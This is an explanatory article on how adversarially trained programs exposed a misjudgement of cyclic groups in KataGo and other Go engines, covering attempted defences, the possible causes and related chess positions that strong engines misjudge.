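AlphaGo Zero, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo all had trouble with ladders, and they did not learn this weakness from each other's games. Leela Zero's problems were public before Facebook released ELF. But the three programs used the same kind of network, the same search and nearly the same inputs, which is enough to explain the shared weakness. This convergence therefore comes from their design and is little evidence about which moves are good in Go.

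Leela Zero and ELF both had trouble with ladders, but they may have made opposite mistakes. Uberdude recalled in xela's thread that Leela Zero, at around network 157, tended to play as if ladders worked, while ELF tended to play as if they didn't. This is one user's impression, but xela's table fits the claim about Leela Zero, since network 157 gave the broken ladder a prior of 93%. If the impression is right, the design made both programs unreliable at ladders, but the direction of their errors depended on the individual training run.

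Ladders come up in ordinary games, and any amateur can recognise a misread one, so people noticed the weakness within months of Leela Zero's launch. Cyclic groups are rare in normal play, and Wang and colleagues had to train a program to attack KataGo before they learned that engines misjudge them.

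## The cyclic-group weakness across Go programs

A cyclic group is a connected group of stones that forms a closed ring around other stones. Here is a simplified example cut out of a larger board, with X for Black and O for White:

```
O O O O O O O O O
O X X X X X X X O
O X O O O O O X O
O X O . O . O X O
O X O O O O O X O
O X X X X X X X O
O O O O a O O O O
```

White's inner stones have two eyes, so Black can never capture them. White's outer stones surround the black ring, whose only liberty is *a*. White plays there and captures all 20 black stones. A person can see the danger by counting the ring's liberties, but several strong engines rate such rings as safe until it is too late to save them. Wu, KataGo's author, suspects that their networks count the same liberties more than once as they go around the ring.

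### Training against a frozen opponent

Wang and colleagues found this weakness by training a second program, an adversarial policy, to beat KataGo. They froze KataGo's weights so it could not adapt. The adversary could only make legal moves and had no access to those weights, but it could run KataGo's network on any position.

The training resembles self-play, except that the adversary plays against KataGo instead of itself. It learns only from its own turns, because the aim is to exploit KataGo and not to imitate it. Its search also treats the two players differently. On the adversary's turns it follows the usual MCTS rule. On KataGo's turns it draws a move at random from KataGo's policy prior:

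$$a \sim \mathbf{p}_{\text{KataGo}}(s)$$

Suppose the adversary could set a trap that KataGo can escape with a single move, and KataGo's prior gives that move a probability of 30%. An ordinary search would soon find the escape and value the trap near −1, a loss for the adversary. The adversary's search follows the escape in only about 30% of its simulations, so the adversary values the trap at about $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$ and is likely to set it.

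This model of KataGo is accurate only when KataGo plays without search. Wang and colleagues also tested a version that runs KataGo's search at each of KataGo's turns, but this multiplies the computation by KataGo's number of visits.

The adversary's network started from random weights and would have lost almost every game to a full-strength KataGo. Its first opponent was therefore an early KataGo network that had six blocks and used no search. The adversary moved on to a stronger opponent whenever it won more than half of its games, a threshold later raised to three quarters. It played against 11 versions of KataGo's network in turn, then faced the last one with increasing amounts of search, up to 131,072 visits per move. It played about a million games, under 2% of the number KataGo had played, and its training used 14% as much compute as KataGo's.

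### The course of a winning game

A Go expert on the team analysed one of the adversary's wins in detail. KataGo played Black and searched 1,600 visits per move.

1. The adversary opened with poor moves. Before move 10, KataGo estimated its own chances at over 90%, and a strong human in its place would also have had a large advantage.
2. At move 20, the adversary began to build a small square group in one quarter of the board. By normal standards this group was dead. Elsewhere the adversary mostly played close to the edge, which left the centre to KataGo.
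3. At move 74, the adversary began using the dead stones to surround KataGo's stones around them. Over the next hundred or so moves, KataGo's group in the top left looped around and connected to itself, while the adversary gradually closed it in.
4. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring and won by a huge margin. Even someone who had played Go for only a few months might have found a saving move. KataGo played elsewhere, and the adversary's next move made the capture unavoidable.
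5. The game continued for another 109 moves, but KataGo had no way to recover.

In a typical loss, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game. The estimate often collapses only one move before the adversary captures the ring. Sometimes it swings first, as between moves 248 and 272 of one game, during a ko fight. The adversary's estimates change more slowly and are less confident.

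The final scores are lopsided whoever wins. The team's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, shows eight games against KataGo at 10 million visits. The adversary won six by between 89.5 and 167.5 points and lost the other two by 127.5 and 282.5. It gives up most of the board to build the trap, so it has little left if the capture fails.

The attack also requires a large board. The adversary sets up rings only on boards of at least 12×12, and it beats KataGo only on those sizes.

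### What more search achieves

The adversary used 600 visits per move in all of these matches:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo plays better than any human at about 128 visits. Ten million visits is nearly 17,000 times as many as the adversary used, and takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The 72% win rate comes from only 50 games, so the true rate could be from about 58% to 84%.

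More search helps KataGo. In ten positions from games it had lost at 1,600 visits, each showing its last chance to win, KataGo found a winning move in eight when given 500,000 visits. But those games were against an earlier adversary that had trained against at most 256 visits. The final adversary trained against far more search and set deeper traps. KataGo's last chance came an average of 8.4 moves before the capture in the final adversary's wins against 10 million visits, compared with 6.4 moves in the earlier adversary's wins.

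The team also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost at 1 million visits and let it search each for a billion visits. KataGo still chose a losing move in all five. The network's errors here are probably all in the same direction, so the search cannot average them out. The estimate changes only once the search reaches positions very close to the capture.

### Two channels in layer 26

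The team also looked inside KataGo's network for the source of the misjudgement. They built pairs of positions that differ by one or two stones, so that the ring is complete in one and broken in the other. The best moves and the safety of every group are the same in both, and the score differs by at most one point, but many versions of KataGo evaluate the two positions very differently.

KataGo's network has about 40 layers, each with 256 channels. At layer 25, the activations for the two positions were still fairly similar. At layer 26, a few channels, two in particular, differed across the whole board. The same two channels stood out in all three pairs the team examined, though more faintly in the pair where the ring was not in danger. As a control, the team altered a stone in a position where the ring was already broken, and the channels showed nothing unusual.

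The two channels also differed between this network and a later version of KataGo that had trained on some ring positions. But the networks began to diverge several layers earlier, so the channels may reflect a mistake that starts before layer 26.

This evidence is correlational. Du used activation patching to study ladders, but Wang and colleagues did not try it on the ring channels. Nobody seems to have published a similar analysis of how Leela Zero or ELF OpenGo handles rings, so their networks may go wrong in a different place.

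### Evidence from other engines

The best evidence that other engines share the weakness comes from their games against the same adversary, which had trained only on KataGo. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero at 40,000 visits and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo at 80,000 visits. In a comment under *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an online explainer of the attack, the team said the adversary won these games by capturing rings.

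These win rates of 6.1% and 3.5% are low, but the adversary would have had practically no chance without a specific weakness to exploit. With these settings, both engines are stronger than any human player. A player who wins 3.5% of games by ordinary means is about 580 Elo points weaker than the opponent, roughly the gap between the world's top player and the 250th. The adversary is far weaker than that. It loses to amateurs, and after more than 2,300 games on a public server it was ranked around 17 kyu, a novice's level.

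People can also carry out the attack without a computer's help. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the paper's authors, did so after learning it from the adversary's game records. Pelrine first builds a small group for the engine to surround, then loosely surrounds the engine's stones around it. The last step is to make the capture certain before the engine defends, while keeping enough of the rest of the board to win.

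Pelrine beat both KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits. In the game against Leela Zero, the inner group was in place by move 61. At move 95 Pelrine chose a surrounding move over a safer connection, and by move 156 he had surrounded the ring. Leela Zero could still have survived by capturing one of the surrounding groups, but it did not and resigned after losing the ring at move 199.

Pelrine also won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot then available on the KGS Go server, a version of KataGo run by someone outside the team. In further games, Pelrine still won after giving the bot a head start of three, five and then nine handicap stones, which are placed on the board before play begins. A human professional given nine stones would be practically certain to beat any opponent.

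Other players have since beaten ELF OpenGo, FineArt and SAI in the same way. Wang and colleagues don't say how many attempts this took, so these wins show that the attack can work on those engines but not how reliably.

Wu tested ring positions directly, so he did not have to steer a game towards one. In a comment under the same explainer, he reports that Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo all gave badly wrong priors and values on particular ring positions, "just like KataGo", but he gives no figures. He also edited many positions to break the ring while leaving the inner group surrounded, and KataGo's misjudgement disappeared.

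The evidence for Golaxy is weaker. The team mentions a video in which Golaxy and FineArt misjudge ring positions, but no one seems to have reported a win against Golaxy using the attack.

| Engine | Wins by the KataGo-trained adversary | Wins by people using the attack | Misjudged test positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leela Zero | 8 of 132 | Yes, including Pelrine's game | Yes, according to Wu |
| ELF OpenGo | 5 of 142 | Yes, number unknown | Yes, according to Wu |
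| MiniGo | Not tested | No report | Yes, according to Wu |
| SAI | Not tested | Yes, number unknown | No report |
| FineArt | Not tested | Yes, number unknown | Yes, in a video |
| Golaxy | Not tested | No report | Yes, in a video |

KataGo, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo each generated their own training games, so at least three separate training runs led to the same misjudgement. The six programs besides KataGo are not all independent cases, because SAI shares code with Leela Zero, which used some of ELF's data. The three separate runs also all used convolutional networks that learned by imitating a tree search. As with ladders, this shared design could explain the shared weakness, and we can't tell from these engines whether a very different design would avoid it.

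### Why a shared misjudgement can produce few wins

The adversary beat KataGo almost every time and Leela Zero only about once in 16 games. This could suggest that Leela Zero handles rings much better. But a misjudgement is only one of the things the attack needs:

$$P(\text{win}) = P(\text{ring}) \times P(\text{misjudged}\mid\text{ring}) \times P(\text{capture}\mid\text{misjudged ring})$$

A win rate as low as the one against Leela Zero is compatible with a severe misjudgement. Suppose, hypothetically, that an engine misjudges 90% of the surrounded rings it gets into. If the adversary creates one in 20% of its games and completes a third of the captures it could make, it wins $0.2 \times 0.9 \times 0.33$, or about 6%, of its games.

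Leela Zero and ELF probably made both of the other steps harder. The adversary's search predicted KataGo's moves even when its opponent was another engine. In the game described above, KataGo made almost 60 moves between the start of the encirclement and the losing mistake. If Leela Zero chose a different move from KataGo one time in ten, the adversary would mispredict about six moves over that many turns.

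Even against KataGo, the adversary lost some games because it predicted its opponent's moves poorly. The team examined ten of these losses. In all ten, the adversary had set up a ring or a ring with one stone missing. In four, it could have captured the ring but let it escape, sometimes because its search did not predict that KataGo would defend. In the other six, KataGo broke out, usually with moves that it might also have played to finish off a won game.

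In a separate set of 50 games against KataGo at 1 million visits, the adversary lost nine, five of them after reaching a winning position. The team reran the adversary's search from these five positions, simulating more of KataGo's search. With enough simulation, the adversary found the right move in all five.

An engine can also escape the trap without judging it correctly. An early six-block KataGo network became harder to beat while the adversary was learning to capture large groups from the later networks. The team's expert thinks the early network was no better than the later ones at judging these positions. When it was ahead, it played many unnecessary defensive moves, as human beginners do, and some of them happened to save the group.

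The eight wins against Leela Zero therefore don't measure how often it misjudges rings. Training an adversary against Leela Zero itself would give a much better estimate. Wu expects such an adversary to win consistently, but nobody seems to have published the experiment.

### Exploits tied to one program

The team's first successful adversary exploited a different mistake. It took one corner of the board and scattered stones over the area KataGo controlled. Human players would agree that these stones were dead and remove them at the end of the game, but the Tromp-Taylor rules leave them on the board, so the empty points next to them count for neither side. KataGo, playing without search, passed while the stones were still there. The adversary then passed too, which ended the game with the adversary ahead.

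KataGo made this mistake in 247 of 250 games. After its last move before passing, it predicted on average that it would win by about 135 points, but it then lost by 86. KataGo had trained under these rules, so a difference between the training and testing rules did not cause the mistake. Wang and colleagues suspect that the positions were too unlike those from self-play.

Finding this pass attack took 0.13% of KataGo's training compute, much less than finding the ring attack. It was also much easier to stop. The pass adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, about 15% at eight visits and none at 32. The team then patched KataGo so it could not pass while it had legal moves outside its own secure territory. The pass adversary lost all 1,000 test games against the patched version, which the team used to train the adversary that discovered the ring attack.

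Wang and colleagues report no games between the pass adversary and other engines, so it is unknown whether those engines share this fault. The attack carried over poorly even between versions of KataGo. As the adversary specialised in beating the last network, its win rate against an earlier network, from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training, fell to around 22%.

The patch created a new fault. In a seki, a standoff between two groups, whoever moves first loses stones, so both players should leave it alone. The patched KataGo sometimes had no other legal move, and a rule the researchers had added barred it from passing, so it gave its stones away. Another adversary learned to set up this situation consistently but lost to the unpatched KataGo.

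The ring adversary used several less general exploits earlier in its training. The expert could find no consistent strategy in its early wins against weak KataGo networks. After about 220 million training steps, the adversary was surrounding large KataGo groups with many stones that KataGo could capture immediately, until the groups ran out of liberties. This worked against later networks without search but almost never at 4,096 visits. Ring attacks became the adversary's main strategy at around 270 million steps.

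The order of opponents probably filtered out exploits that depended on one network or on the absence of search, because these stopped winning when the opponent changed. The ring attack still worked after several changes of network and large increases in search. A weakness that persists through such changes is more likely to come from something the networks have in common, which may be why the attack also works on other engines.

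Timbers and colleagues (2022) used a similar method to attack a proprietary replica of AlphaZero. Their adversary won 90% of games against the replica without search and 65% at 800 visits, according to Wang and colleagues. At 800 visits, the replica was probably between the level of a top-300 professional and slightly above the best humans.

Their exploit appears to differ from the ring attack. A final position in an early version of their paper does not look like the result of capturing a large ring, and the fault may have involved passing at the end of the game. If so, the exploit was closer to the pass attack on KataGo. This doesn't show that AlphaZero handles rings correctly, because an adversary that already wins with one exploit is unlikely to find another. Wang and colleagues discovered the ring attack only after they had blocked the pass attack.

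### KataGo's strength in ordinary play

The best human players still cannot match KataGo by playing normally. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it 2–1 in Seoul, but with a two-stone handicap in every game, worth a lead of roughly 17 or 18 points. Shin lost the first game and won the others by 4.5 and 11.5 points. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) reports that Shin had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move.

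Shin won by protecting the initial lead. According to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), Shin opened the second game with the flying knife because this long, established sequence fills much of the board and leaves KataGo less room to catch up. In the third game, Shin avoided fights and took solid territory. Neither account mentions a ring. KataGo had been training on some ring positions since December 2022, so a ring attack might not have worked as it did for Pelrine.

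Pelrine had beaten KataGo years before Shin's match, although some reports, including PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*, call Shin the first human to defeat it. *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (천, 2026) more precisely describes him as the first player to beat it in an official game.

The handicaps show how far the two kinds of play can differ. Shin received two stones and still lost a game, while Pelrine, an amateur, gave a KataGo bot nine stones and won. They played different versions of KataGo under different conditions, so the handicaps do not measure the gap exactly.

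In August 2026 Ke Jie, an eight-time world champion who lost 3–0 to AlphaGo in 2017, said during a livestream that people can now beat the strongest Go programs by "playing dumb". 三言财经's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) quotes Ke as saying that this relies on a bug, not real strength. In Ke's account, researchers first used a very weak program to beat a strong one, and people then found that they could do the same, even after giving the engine nine handicap stones. The article does not mention rings, but Ke's account closely matches the work of Wang and colleagues.

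Ke describes the method as chaotic play that the engine follows until it is worn down. Chaotic play alone is not enough. Wang and colleagues tested simple programs that played random moves or filled in the edge of the board, and none did well once KataGo used even four visits of search. Ke also said that knowing about the bug in 2017 would have guaranteed a win over AlphaGo. AlphaGo may well have had the same weakness, but outsiders cannot check because DeepMind never released it.

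## Attempts to remove the cyclic weakness from KataGo

The engines that misjudge rings are too similar in design for us to find the cause by comparing them, but changing one part of that design and testing again might reveal it. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025) tried three defences. Two gave KataGo more experience of rings, and the third replaced its convolutional network with a different type.

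To test each defence, the team froze the defended network and used Wang and colleagues' method to train a new adversary against it. Testing only against the old adversary would show little, because an engine can learn to beat one fixed opponent without correcting the misjudgement that caused its losses.

The defences had to do little to match a human player. In the main ring attacks the team found, the adversary's group inside the ring has few liberties, and the defender can capture it before the adversary captures the ring. The team estimates that an amateur would defend correctly virtually every time.

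### Example positions in KataGo's training

From December 2022, Wu started 0.08% of KataGo's self-play training games from hand-written positions based on the original attack. He later added ring positions that online players had found, which raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary had won 97% of its games against a 2022 network but won none against the December 2023 network.

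Retrained adversaries still won. The full version of the paper, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), gives these results for adversaries that had each trained against the network in question or its close predecessors:

| KataGo network | Adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits | At 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 47% | – |
| December 2023 | 65% | 27% |
| May 2024 | 75% | 56% |

The win rates depend on which attack an adversary happens to learn as well as on how good the defence is, so their rise doesn't mean that KataGo was getting worse. The adversary trained against the May 2024 network also won 35% of its games against the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits, compared with 27% for the adversary trained against that older network. The older network therefore already had the weakness that the newer adversary exploited, but the adversary trained against it had not found that weakness,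 despite receiving almost four times as much additional training.

In February 2024, Wu added positions from the attacks on the December network to KataGo's training, and KataGo learned from them. By May, the ring adversary that had won 65% of its games at 4,096 visits was winning 3%. A new adversary, however, won by building a larger, oblong ring. Its extra training took 293 GPU-days, and its whole training history, including the original attack, used 9% as much compute as KataGo's.

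The defence also appears to have left fewer ways to attack KataGo. The December adversary built nearly the same shape inside the ring every time, while the original attack had been more varied. Tseng and colleagues suspect that only a narrow attack still worked reliably. KataGo had needed several hundred million training steps to learn to resist the original attack. It learned to resist this variant faster, possibly because some of what it had learned earlier carried over.

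### The gift attack

One adversary found a different weakness in the December 2023 network. Its training started from an early version of the original adversary, saved before that program had learned the cyclic attack. It won 91% of its games when the network used 512 visits, which is enough search for superhuman play.

The attack depends on superko, the form of the ko rule that covers every earlier position in the game. It works as follows:

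1. KataGo has a single stone that the adversary has almost surrounded. KataGo adds a second stone next to it, for no good reason.
2. The adversary captures both stones.
3. KataGo now needs to capture one stone back. But this would leave the board exactly as it was before step 1, so the rule forbids it.
4. The adversary has arranged the position so that one of its dead groups comes back to life, and KataGo loses the game.

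KataGo had trained under superko rules, and its network receives an input marking the moves these rules forbid. But Wu found that the network's outputs in such positions didn't change with the version of the rule. The same shape comes up fairly often in ordinary games, where a different order of moves makes the recapture legal and the gift harmless. Wu's best guess is that the network learned how the shape usually works and applied that to the exception. Older KataGo networks misjudge these positions too.

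The gift is a mistake of only two or three moves, so more search corrects it much more easily than it does a misjudged ring. Wu also corrected it by adding positions from the attack to the training data, after which the adversary lost all 200 of its games against the May 2024 network at 512 visits.

The two weaknesses may have a similar origin. In both cases, a judgement that is right in nearly all training positions is wrong in a rare kind of position. The gift attack also shows that a network may not use a relevant fact even when that fact is among its inputs.

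### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Example positions cover only known attacks, so Tseng and colleagues automated the process, starting from the 2022 network and the original adversary. In each round, they trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then froze KataGo and trained the adversary to beat it. While KataGo was training, 18% of its games were against the adversary, a far larger share than in its main training run, and the rest were ordinary self-play.

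KataGo quickly learned to win more than 95% of its games at 256 visits against each adversary it trained on, though it rarely reached 100%. It also kept winning against the adversaries from earlier rounds. Its training data still included games from every previous round, which reduced the risk of forgetting an old defence while learning a new one.

After the ninth defence phase, the team trained one last adversary. It won 59% of its games against the defended network at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536, although it had never trained against more than 512 visits. Its training used 26% as much total compute as the defended network's.

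All nine adversaries attacked rings, but in different ways. The first built a small living group inside the ring, and the second built a very large one. In the fourth to sixth rounds, the adversary took territory and let KataGo invade and cut off part of it, which completed the ring. The last adversary tended toward a small diamond of stones inside a square ring. A person who could defend against one of these minor variations could almost certainly defend against them all, but KataGo's network seems to have needed separate practice for each.

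A failed attempt to train an adversary is weak evidence that a network is safe. The adversaries in rounds five, six and eight made slow progress and did poorly against the networks they were trained to beat, but the last adversary beat the networks from all nine rounds. The three that struggled had probably got stuck refining a poor version of the attack.

The team also trained two adversaries against the final network without practice against the networks from earlier rounds. One started from the same early version as the gift adversary, before the discovery of ring attacks. It still learned a ring attack and won 81% of its games at 512 visits, using about 5% of the defended network's compute.

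That attack relies on the bamboo joint, a common and normally strong shape in which two pairs of stones face each other across a gap two points long. If the opponent plays on one of the two points, the defender plays on the other and the pairs stay connected. The adversary leads KataGo to build a ring with such joints in it, surrounds the ring and then plays into one of the gaps. KataGo answers on the other point, as it would in almost any other game. But that point was the ring's last liberty, and the adversary captures the whole ring on the next move. KataGo could have captured one of several loose enemy stones instead.

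The second adversary started from the finished ring attack and won 91% of its games at 512 visits. At 4,096 visits, the two adversaries' win rates fell to 4% and 5%. Nine rounds of training had therefore made the network harder to attack, but the last adversary won 42% of its games at 65,536 visits, so an attack that works against deep search still existed.

Training the adversaries took 18 times as much compute as training the defender, which limited the number of rounds. The defended network was also weaker at ordinary Go. At 4,096 visits each, the undefended 2022 network beat it in 66% of games, a lead of about 115 Elo points.

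### A network without convolutions

Wu had proposed that convolutional networks, which update each point from its neighbours, might be especially prone to misjudging rings. To test this, Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program that uses a vision transformer, a type of network developed for images. The transformer splits the board into 100 patches of 2×2 points (with one extra row and column so that the board divides evenly). At every layer, each patch can draw on information from any other.

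The team trained the program from scratch, only on games it played against itself. It has 16 layers, and training took 563 GPU-days, a small fraction of the computing KataGo has used. It is weaker than KataGo with the same amount of search, but the team estimates that at 32,768 visits it plays at about the level of the best human players. It won two of three games against professionals.

The original adversary, retrained against this program, won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. Without retraining, it won 2.5% at 512 visits.

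The lower number is more informative than the 78%, which shows that the transformer can be beaten but not that it has the same weakness as KataGo. An adversary adapts to its opponent during training, so this one might have found a flaw that only the transformer has. Its rings look different from earlier ones, with small groups inside them and little open space left on the board. A commenter under *Beyond the Board*, the team's summary of the work, accepted that convolutions did not cause the weakness but suspected that the original form of the attack might still have been specific to convolutional networks.

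The original adversary's 2.5% win rate against the transformer is hard to explain that way. The adversary had trained only against KataGo's convolutional networks, so it could not have adapted to the transformer, and it plays too much like a novice to win by ordinary means. The transformer shared no training games with those networks. Most likely, it learned independently to misjudge rings, in a way similar enough for the same trap to work. The adversary won at a similar rate, 3.5%, against ELF OpenGo, a convolutional engine.

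The team also found that the transformer misjudges ring positions on boards as small as 11×11. On a board that size, information doesn't have far to travel even in a convolutional network, so distance alone is unlikely to explain the mistakes.

The experiment changed only one part of the design. The transformer program has the same inputs and output layers as KataGo, the same kind of search and a similar training procedure, and any of these could still contribute to the weakness. A much deeper transformer might also do better. The attacks on KataGo took little compute compared with KataGo's training. In contrast, the retrained adversary's total training used more than four times as much compute as the transformer's, although most of that went into the original attack.

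### A partly transformer-based network

Ju and colleagues' network, ResTNet, was better at predicting ladders, and they also tested it on rings. It alternates two convolutional blocks with one transformer block. They compared it with a purely convolutional network of the same depth, using 24 games in which the original adversary had trapped KataGo.

They first asked both networks who would own the stones in the ring at the end of the game, on a scale from −1 for White to 1 for Black. The mean squared error was 2.58 for the convolutional network and 1.07 for ResTNet. If the correct answer is 1 and a network answers $x$, the squared error is $(1-x)^2$. A network that always answered 0, meaning "no idea", would have an error of 1, and one that was always completely wrong would have an error of 4. On average, then, the convolutional network was confidently wrong, while ResTNet did about as well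 as a network with no opinion. (An average like this can also hide a mixture of right and wrong answers.)

Ju and colleagues then took positions from these games where a ring had already formed and had both networks play on from them against the adversary, 30 times for each game. The adversary won 70% of the time against the convolutional network and 24% against ResTNet. This is a large improvement, but Ju and colleagues didn't retrain the adversary against ResTNet. KataGo's own defences also looked much better against the old adversary than against a new one.

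The convolutional network and ResTNet both learned from a million games between strong human players, without any self-play. The convolutional network still misjudged rings badly, so self-play can't be necessary for the weakness.

### Three explanations

Wu attributes the weakness to a local rule that networks learn for judging groups, which fails on rings. Suppose a network counts a group's liberties by moving along its stones, adding each stone's own liberties to the total arriving from one side and passing the sum to the next stone. In a line of stones, the totals that reach a stone from its left and right never overlap, so adding them to its own liberties gives the right answer. In a ring, the same liberty arrives from both sides, so a ring with one liberty left would seem to have two, or four if the totals went round again.

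KataGo already receives liberties as an input, so its network may be double-counting something less precise, such as room to make eyes. In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu gives another example of a rule that usually works. An eye is normally false, meaning the opponent can eventually break it, if the opponent holds at least two of its four diagonal points. In a ring-shaped group, the stones around such an eye can be connected through the rest of the ring, which makes the eye real. Human players also find this confusing, but usually understand it once someone explains it.

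The vision transformer made the same mistake without relying on convolutions, which is strong evidence against convolutions being the reason that networks learn such rules. KataGo was also vulnerable despite having layers that combine information from the whole board. ResTNet's better results suggest that convolutions make the problem worse, but they don't seem to be necessary for it to occur.

A faulty rule could also explain the weakness in networks without convolutions. A transformer can learn to rely mostly on neighbouring stones, and training will favour this if it gives the right answer for almost every group in the training games. If this explanation is right, any network trained on very few rings will misjudge them.

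Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause of the weakness. A program that only plays an opponent with the same strength and habits may settle into a style in which neither side ever tests the other's rings. If self-play is the cause, the type of network shouldn't matter much, which fits the transformer result, and more varied opponents should help. Bill Spight's "mutual blindness" explanation for ladders was similar.

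Two findings suggest that lack of variety in self-play is not the whole explanation. Ju and colleagues' convolutional network learned from human games and had the same weakness. Rings are rare in human games too, so this would fit if their rarity is the underlying problem. And in the nine-round experiment, KataGo played almost a fifth of its training games against ring attackers but still lost to a new one. This second finding is less clear evidence, because each round added only one adversary, whose games were probably much alike. Training against a large and varied population of opponents would be a better test, and Tseng and colleagues recommend trying it.

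The most general explanation is that deep networks learn from large numbers of similar examples and do not pick up the underlying concept as people do. Wu leans towards this view in the interview. Rings vary in their size, the eyes they contain, the liberties of the groups inside and outside, and whether there is a ko. Even ten independent yes-or-no features would give 1,024 combinations. Ordinary groups vary just as much, but self-play produces enough of them for the network to learn most cases.

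This predicts that every defence based on more examples will leave some variants that still work, whatever the type of network, and so far that has been true. The claim is hard to refute, though, because one can always blame a failed defence on deep learning in general. Some of the evidence also counts against it. After nine rounds of training, KataGo held two newly trained adversaries to win rates of 5% or less at 4,096 visits, so it had learned something that generalised beyond the attacks it had seen. Leela Zero's 40-block network learned to recognise simple ladder breakers in many different places, including some it had probably not seen in exactly that form.

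The evidence best fits a combination of these explanations. Self-play keeps rings rare in the games that networks learn from, so a simple rule that fails on rings barely increases their training loss. Convolutions may also make this faulty rule easier to learn. Training on examples of one kind of ring corrects the rule for similar rings, but not for all rings.

All of the defended programs still learned by imitating a tree search. QZero, the Go program that learns without one, would be a useful comparison, but nobody seems to have tested it on rings. If it judged them correctly, tree search would again be a possible cause of the weakness. If it misjudged them, that would strengthen the case that rare data is the main cause, although its network is also convolutional.

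### KataGo's networks since 2024

Wu says in the Go Magic interview that KataGo now correctly evaluates the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong. He still considers the problem unsolved, because some unusual combination of a large ring and a complicated fight can always defeat the network.

No one seems to have published a test of a retrained adversary against a KataGo network newer than May 2024. Tseng and colleagues chose the strongest network of the existing size at that time, because running KataGo's new, larger networks would have required updating their software. KataGo's training site lists much larger networks since then, including a very strong 40-block model from April 2026, but its announcements don't mention rings.

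In the summer of 2026, KataGo also released networks based on transformers. *Transformers are here*, an announcement from the Go analysis service AI Sensei, reports that they play better at about the same speed and misread complicated fights less often. It is unclear whether this improvement extends to rings. The vision transformer's losses suggest that the new design will not be enough to remove the weakness, but KataGo's networks are much stronger than the vision transformer and may also have learned from the ring positions in KataGo's training data.

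Ke Jie's claim that people can still beat the strongest programs suggests that some version of the weakness remains, but he did not say which programs or networks he meant. Testing this would require training a new adversary against a current network. Training the last successful adversary took less than a year of computing on a single graphics processor, though each training game would take more computation with a larger network.

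## Chess positions that strong engines misjudge

Chess engines may have an equivalent of the cyclic weakness in Go engines, but the evidence for it is much weaker. Researchers have collected positions that strong chess engines misjudge. None of the studies below trained an opponent against Leela Chess Zero or Stockfish. The studies show that the engines make errors, but rarely that an opponent could cause them.

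### The Penrose position

A fortress is a position in which one side has far less material but the other side can't break through, so the game is a draw. The physicist Roger Penrose proposed an extreme example in 2017, with White to move. Capital letters are White's pieces, small letters are Black's, and P or p is a pawn:

```
8  . . . . . . . .
7  p . . . . . . .
6  k p P . . . . .
5  q r p . b . . .
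4  r p P . . b . .
3  p P . . . . b .
2  P . . . K . . .
1  . . . . . . . .
   a b c d e f g h
```

White has only a king and four pawns against a queen, two rooks, three bishops and five pawns. But White's pawns lock in everything Black has except the bishops. All three bishops move only on dark squares, so they can't attack White's pawns, which stand on light squares. White's king can also keep moving between light squares until the game is drawn, either because a position occurs three times or because 50 moves pass without a capture or pawn move.

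White has seven legal moves. The four king moves keep the draw. The other three advance the pawn on c6 or capture a rook, and they lose because they let Black's pieces out.

In *Diversifying AI*, Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023) gave this position to a briefly trained AlphaZero network. The network's prior was about the same for drawing and losing moves. It predicted a win for White without search and a loss after search. A web version of Stockfish, running below full strength, also rated the position as bad for White. It rated the position a draw when the team removed two of the bishops, but not when they removed only one.

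The bishops may matter because they increase the number of possible arrangements. If White only moves the king between light squares, the king and three bishops can be arranged in about 60,000 ways, compared with about 7,500 for two bishops and about 600 for one. More arrangements let Black avoid repeating a position for longer while keeping the same material advantage. Zahavy and colleagues suggest that the size of this advantage also contributes to the engine's error. Their tests support both explanations. Stockfish recognised the draw when three pawns replaced the second bishop, which left the material unchanged, but failed again when the researchers added a fourth pawn.

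### Hard puzzles and a varied team

The same study measured how often engines fail on three sets of hard puzzles. In the Penrose set, which has 53 positions, mostly fortresses and blocked positions, the engine has to judge whether White wins, draws or loses. In the other two sets, it has to find the right moves. The study compared ordinary AlphaZero with a single network that can play as ten different players. Nine of the ten received an extra reward for placing their pieces differently from the other players.

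| Puzzle set | Ordinary AlphaZero | Answer chosen by the team of ten | At least one of the ten correct | Stockfish 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penrose set (53 positions) | 45% | 50% | 55% | 57% |
| Challenge set (15) | 30% | 42% | 53% | 51% |
| Hard Talkchess set (200) | 66% | 78% | 84% | 88% |

These results come from long searches, with 100 million simulations per position for AlphaZero and the team, and 20 minutes per move for Stockfish. The scores on the Penrose set are worse than they look. The correct answer is a draw in 46 of the 53 positions, so a program that always answered "draw" would score 87%.

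However, the exact rates are uncertain because the paper gives two very different scores for AlphaZero with 1 million simulations on the Penrose set, 3.64% and 40.88%, and doesn't explain the difference.

AlphaZero missed about 29 of the 53 Penrose positions and Stockfish 15 missed about 23, so despite their similar failure rates, they could have missed entirely different ones. Within the AlphaZero family, some errors depend on the training run, since three ordinary networks trained from different seeds together solved more puzzles than one did alone. But all ten players on the varied team missed the same 24 or so Penrose positions, even though they were trained to differ. These players share most of one network, so this is only weak evidence that separate runs share a blind spot.

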